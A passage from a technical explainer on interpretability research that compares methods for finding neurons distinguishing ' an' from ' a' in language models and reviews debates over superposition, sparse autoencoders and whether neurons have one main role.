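| Neurons from the group still active | Mean relative entropy |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
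| Only the strongest, in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing even the strongest neuron did no harm as long as the other five remained. Someone who ablated the neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them matters.

Nobody has yet published a direct test of the pairwise method using these six neurons. One could rank all of Llama's neurons by the distance between their activations on " an" and on " a", and check whether the six are near the top. If they are, distance alone would have found neurons that the model demonstrably uses.

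### Reading a neuron's weights as words

Attribution still requires choosing tokens. Multiplying a neuron's weights by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token without any text, but the scores for a polysemantic neuron are a confusing mixture. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* tries to separate this mixture with a method called ROTATE.

The method starts from a neuron's weight vector and rotates it until a few tokens stand out from the rest, as measured by kurtosis, while a penalty keeps the new direction close to the original. It then masks those tokens and repeats the search, up to 50 times. Each direction, called a vocabulary channel, should correspond to one concept. Kurtosis is a sensible guide because it is unusually high in neurons already known to encode a single concept. The typical such neuron ranked above 90 percent of random neurons from the same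 layers by kurtosis in Llama-2-7B, and above 95 percent in OLMo-7B.

To check a channel taken from the gate weights, a language model described it in words and wrote 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the neuron's peak activations were significantly higher on the matching texts, so the check also compares two activation distributions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71 percent of channels passed in layer 18 and 58 percent in layer 22. Directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained models that split activations into features, passed 41 to 49 percent of the time. Random directions passed 20 to 25 percent of the time, so passing isn't strong evidence for any one channel.

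The study chose those two layers because the residual stream there aligns well with the unembedding, and the method's advantage was greatest in middle to late layers. The method therefore shares attribution's weakness in early layers, where many token detectors are. In a search for token-selective neurons, it is probably most useful for suggesting comparison tokens. If one of a neuron's channels contains " an" and another contains unrelated words, those words belong among the tokens whose distributions one collects.

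### Which question each method answers

The table compares the three methods for the choice between " a" and " an". Neuron J is the one from the comparison with probing, whose activation helps only in combination with another neuron's:

| | Ranking by distance | Probing | Direct logit attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which neurons have different activations on the two tokens? | Can a classifier tell the tokens apart from these neurons? | How much does a neuron directly raise one token's score over the other's? |
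| What one needs | activations on both tokens | the same, plus training and held-out text | activations, output weights and unembedding |
| Neuron J | misses it | finds it, if the probe includes its partner | depends only on its output weights |
| Neuron K, separates but doesn't write | finds it | finds it | misses it |
| Neuron L, writes but doesn't separate | misses it | misses it | finds it |
| Direction of the effect on the score | not shown | not shown | shown, for the direct path |
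| Effects through later layers | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| Most useful for | listing candidate neurons | testing whether a layer has the information | sorting candidates into those that raise and those that lower the score |

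## When a neuron has more than one role

A neuron that separates " an" from " a" may also separate many other pairs, including pairs unrelated to articles. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues show a neuron that is active on six unrelated phrases. A simpler, hypothetical neuron that is high on six unrelated tokens and near zero on the rest of Llama 3's 128,000 would separate each of the six from all the rest, or about 768,000 pairs. Any of those pairs would give a large distance, and a researcher might name the neuron after whichever of the six tokens was in the pair they tested.

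But a neuron can separate many pairs and still have only one role, as long as one description fits everything on the high side. Gibson's neuron for Commonwealth English would presumably separate " whilst" from " while", " favour" from " favor" and " lorry" from " truck" in ordinary text.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples and examines how well people's set matches the model's. The two sets can match well in one direction and badly in the other. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on 95 percent of the occurrences of " an", but " an" accounts for only 10 percent of its strong activations. Someone who checks only the occurrences of " an" will call it an article neuron without seeing that the other 90 percent of its strong activations still need explaining.

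### Superposition and learned features

For several years, the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons was superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". A layer with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own neuron, but it can represent each one as a direction in activation space if the directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular.

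The smallest example has three features and two neurons:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the two activations with that feature's row. If only the first feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. If the first and second are both present, their readings are each 0.5, half the correct value. The scheme therefore works well only when features rarely occur together. Neuron 2 separates every pair of features in the table, although it isn't dedicated to any of them.

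If models do this on a large scale, single neurons are the wrong thing to study, and one should look for the directions instead. Researchers do this mainly with sparse autoencoders. Given a vector of activations $x$, a sparse autoencoder computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + c,$$

and its training pushes $\hat x$ towards $x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. There are usually many more entries in $f$ than in $x$. Each entry is a learned feature with an activation of its own, so one can compare its distributions on two tokens exactly as one would for a neuron.

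The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is one possible cause of it. A commenter imagines a unit that measures entropy. Its activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so an observer without the concept of entropy would call it polysemantic. Haider and colleagues mention two other possible causes. Tokenizers split words into fragments that mean different things in different words, and unlucky initial weights can leave a neuron responding to several concepts even when the model has spare capacity.

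### Several ranges within one unit

A unit that responds to several concepts may respond to each at a different strength. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* looked for this in Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-2 and fine-tuned versions of BERT and DistilBERT, using five sets of labelled texts, such as news articles about world affairs, sports, business or technology. For every unit of a layer's hidden state, Haider and colleagues collected one activation distribution per label.

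In the units with the highest activations, the distributions looked like bell curves with different centres and limited overlap, while in the lowest-ranked units they largely coincided. In one Llama unit, the technology range was centred on texts about microprocessors, with business topics such as subscription plans near its upper edge and some sports near its lower edge. In GPT-2, separate curves began to appear around layers 5 and 6.

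The evidence for the bell shape is weaker than it looks. Haider and colleagues rescaled each distribution and counted it as practically normal if its Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from a standard normal was below 0.1. Between 91 and 99.95 percent of Llama's units passed, depending on the dataset. But an equal mixture of two bell curves centred four standard deviations apart would also pass, with a distance of 0.099, even though it has two obvious peaks. The test therefore can't show that each concept has a single range. The average kurtosis was also between 3.2 and 4.0, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. MLP neurons would probably fit less well than these hidden-state units, because the nonlinearity squeezes negative values together.

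Haider and colleagues then assigned each concept the range

$$[\mu - \tau\sigma,\ \mu + \tau\sigma],$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activations on that concept, and intervened only on activations inside it. Compared with masking whole units, this reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, or 14 in Llama.

For token pairs, the ranges need to be much further apart than a good AUROC might suggest. Neuron A, whose values follow $N(0,1)$ on " a" and $N(2,1)$ on " an", has an AUROC of 0.92. With $\tau = 2.5$, its range for " an" runs from −0.5 to 4.5, which also contains 69 percent of the values on " a". With $\tau = 1$, the range contains only 16 percent of the values on " a", but also only 68 percent of those on " an".

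### A separability score for many concepts

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) asked whether features learned by sparse autoencoders separate concepts more than hidden-state units do. They used Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, existing sparse autoencoders for both, and five labelled datasets. Two label single words, by part of speech or type of name, which is closer to comparing tokens than labelling whole articles is.

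They began with the 80 units that had the highest mean activation for each concept. In the part-of-speech data, about 38 percent of Gemma's top units were shared by all four parts of speech, compared with about 18 percent for the smaller sparse autoencoder. Since a shared unit may still have a different distribution for each concept, they also defined a score that extends the Jensen-Shannon divergence to $k$ concepts:

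$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the unit's density on concept $i$, $M$ is the average of the densities, and $H$ is entropy in bits. Without the square root, the formula gives the fraction of the information needed to identify the concept that is provided by the unit's activation. With two tokens, the full formula equals the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0.70 for neuron A.

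| Average score in Gemma-2-2B | Hidden-state units | Smaller autoencoder (16k features) | Larger autoencoder (65k features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| Types of name | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |

Taking the square root makes these gaps look smaller. A unit that scores 0.343 provides 12 percent of the information about the part of speech, and one that scores 0.600 provides 36 percent.

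However, the score measures how well a unit separates all the concepts, not how selectively it responds to one. A unit with four non-overlapping activation ranges, one for each part of speech, scores 1. A perfect noun detector, with high activations on nouns and the same lower distribution on each of the other three, scores only 0.64. With the 14 encyclopedia categories, a perfect detector of one category would score 0.31, below the average hidden-state unit.

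Fereidouni and colleagues make an exception for units whose activations all belong to one concept, automatically giving them a score of 1. A learned feature can qualify easily because it is exactly zero most of the time, and one that is active only once in the dataset might qualify by accident. A hidden-state unit is almost never exactly zero, so it is unlikely to qualify. This rule may explain some of the difference in the table.

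The interventions are better evidence. In one, Fereidouni and colleagues estimated the probability $\pi(x)$ that an activation of $x$ came from the target concept, then multiplied the activation by $1-\pi(x)$. If the target were " an", neuron A's activation of 2 would have a probability of 0.88 and shrink to 0.24. An activation of 1 would be equally likely to come from either article and would shrink to 0.5. They measured the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. By this measure, learned features did better than hidden-state units in 38 of 40 comparisons, but in only 19 of 40 when they masked whole units instead.

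So learned features are worth considering for cleaner separation when the goal is to act on part of a unit's range, but these results give no reason to prefer them for switching off whole units. Neither study tested MLP neurons, which have their own nonlinearity and may be cleaner than hidden-state coordinates. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that neither neurons nor learned features are both accurate and stable across different texts, and proposes a third kind of unit.

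### Do most neurons have one main role?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons had never needed disentangling. Some of their claims concern which inputs activate a neuron strongly, and others concern how the neuron affects the output. A neuron could respond to one kind of input but affect the output in several ways, or the reverse.

#### Goodfire's case

The broadest claim comes from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main role, about 7 percent had two related roles, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous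 measure.

The essay's best argument against superposition comes from image models. Cammarata trained versions of one network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks combined unrelated concepts in one neuron when they ran out of neurons, the small versions should have had many neurons that responded to arbitrary mixtures.

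For the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to new inputs related to the ones it already detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call them unrelated. Other odd cases came from looking only at the preceding text. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to respond to unrelated text, but in many of those cases it was active because "boat" came next.

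The 90 percent figure is rough, as Cammarata says, because it depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one thing. Counting by pole also makes the result less reassuring for anyone comparing distributions, since a neuron with one role per pole can still have two roles.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLP blocks (experts) and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8 percent, and set the rest to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9 percent. If the original loss were 2, the correct token would become about 6 percent less likely on average.

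To find a neuron's roles, the researchers traced which earlier neurons activate it and how later neurons use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that was far more important than the others. The researchers also wrote a description of each neuron. A judge model given only the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Activations simulated from the description undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. But random text is an easy comparison, because a description that only mentioned "articles" could do well without distinguishing " an" from " a".

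All of this applies mainly to strong activations, above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. These cutoffs suit a fairly rare token such as " an", but a token that makes up more than 3 percent of the text can't have all its occurrences in the top 3 percent. Weak activations can also matter more than an average loss suggests. Kong and colleagues applied a clamp to Llama that changed gate activations only slightly, yet its score on one grammar test fell close to chance.

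#### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap, in work for the Anthropic Fellows Program, acknowledge that neurons activate on unrelated inputs, but they study what the neurons output. They use the J-lens, which translates an intermediate vector into words. It averages Jacobians (matrices that describe how small changes at one point in the model affect later values) over many token positions (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, 2026). Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

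Their main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It promotes the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the neuron's activations doesn't mention John. The gate-up product is negative whenever the neuron's gate is open, so the neuron adds the negative of its output vector. Someone who compared its activations on tokens about passwords and tokens about the Gospels might think it had two unrelated roles, even though it promotes "John" in both contexts.

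The low figure is less surprising given that a neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of its output vector, however many inputs activate it. Later layers could still use different parts of that vector in different contexts. The result also depends on the J-lens, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey note that some positions add very noisy gradients to its average. That noise could hide a weak second concept.

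*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives three theoretical reasons to expect less superposition in neurons than in the residual stream: superposition everywhere would create too much interference, correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile, and the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 458,752 neurons all write to a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, or 112 neurons per coordinate.

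#### The reply about size

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, the share fell with size but the number rose:

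| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even if nearly every neuron has a short description, explaining one of the largest model's predictions this way would involve 286,000 neurons. Particular behaviours can involve far fewer, such as the six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for " an".

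The reply also questions the 7.8 percent figure. Goodfire's model has a shared expert that is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If its neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18 percent. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12 percent is enough to stay within the same loss limit.

The study also found that expert neurons in mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. In two models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. If the router sends " an" to an expert but rarely sends it " a", a neuron in that expert has few values on " a" to compare. Filling the gaps with zeros would make the router's selectivity look like the neuron's. It is better to report how often each token reaches the expert, and to compare the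 neuron's values only on the occurrences that reach it.

| Finding | Firing or output |
|---|---|
| About 90 percent of poles have one main job (Cammarata) | mainly firing, with some study of circuits |
| Most neurons have one dominant mode (Tigges and colleagues) | both |
| Descriptions predict which passages activate a neuron (Tigges and colleagues) | firing |
| Zeroing the weakest 92.2 percent of expert activations raises loss by 2.9 percent (Tigges and colleagues) | output |
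| Two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer (Shone and Dunlap) | output |
| Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number (inneratom-ai) | output |

The reply doesn't contradict the claim about main jobs, because the number of neurons a prediction needs doesn't depend on how many roles each neuron has. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90 percent figure. The Anthropic result doesn't confirm that figure, since a neuron with one meaning in its output may respond to many kinds of input. A distance between two tokens measures firing, so the relevant evidence is Goodfire's, which mostly concerns strong activations on texts that Goodfire chose.

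### Selectivity in larger models

Dravid and colleagues provide evidence on firing from models of many sizes. The number of Rosetta Neurons, which have a mutual best match in a separately trained model, grows roughly as

$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha},$$

where $x$ is the number of neurons in the model and $\alpha$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many matches, so their share falls to a fifth.

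As models grow, these shared neurons become more selective and shift towards subjects such as code and mathematics. The other neurons, a growing majority, stay less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which the most useful features have dedicated neurons and the other features share neurons. But their model assumes that there are more features than neurons, so its success isn't independent evidence for superposition. Cammarata's account, in which a general car neuron splits into specific ones, also predicts more selective neurons in larger models.

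The two accounts differ more on the remaining neurons. This may be partly a matter of definition, because a neuron can have one broad role, such as responding to formal writing, and still be unselective. If a candidate " an" neuron has a match in a separately trained model, that is useful evidence that it isn't an arbitrary mixture. The lack of a match is weaker evidence that it is one, since most neurons have no match.

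### What to check before naming a neuron

A neuron that passes the tests for " an" against " a" and the other articles may also have roles unrelated to articles. One way to look for them is to compute the neuron's typical value on every token in the vocabulary and list the tokens on which it is at least as high as on " an". If " whale" and " 1987" are on the list, comparing " whale" with " dolphin" and " 1987" with " 1988" will show whether the neuron also distinguishes those tokens from similar ones. The tokens with the most negative values need a separate list, because the neuron may have another role there.

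The same token can also do different work in different contexts:

| Context to compare | What it tests |
|---|---|
| " an" in English and in German, where it is a preposition | whether the neuron responds to the article or just to the token |
| " an" in "half an hour" and in other phrases | whether one common phrase accounts for the high values |
| " an" in prose, code and lists of initials | whether the neuron depends on the type of text |
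| " an" before different predicted nouns | whether the neuron anticipates a particular word |
| a prompt that invents a rule, such as "an dog, an cat" | whether the neuron follows normal usage or a pattern in the prompt |

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recommends tests like the invented rule. It points out that Goodfire's conclusions depend on the texts behind them, and that a good explanation should predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. It also suggests testing on gibberish, strange tokens that make models misbehave, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. These are worth including if someone will use the neuron to monitor a model, since ordinary web text contains few of them.

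Finding a neuron's rare roles requires a large sample of its activations. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes. If such a mode accounts for one in 1,000 of a neuron's strong activations, a random sample of 100 will miss it 90 percent of the time, and a sample of about 3,000 is needed for a 95 percent chance of including at least one case.

If unrelated inputs turn up, the neuron's output may explain them, as with "John". One can check which tokens the neuron promotes on each kind of input, accounting for the sign of its activation, and then change the neuron on each kind separately. If it promotes words that begin with a vowel in every case, its name should describe that effect. If it affects unrelated predictions, each role needs its own name and a note of how often it occurs. When only the activations have been tested, "high on the token *an* in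 English prose" is a safer name than "article neuron".
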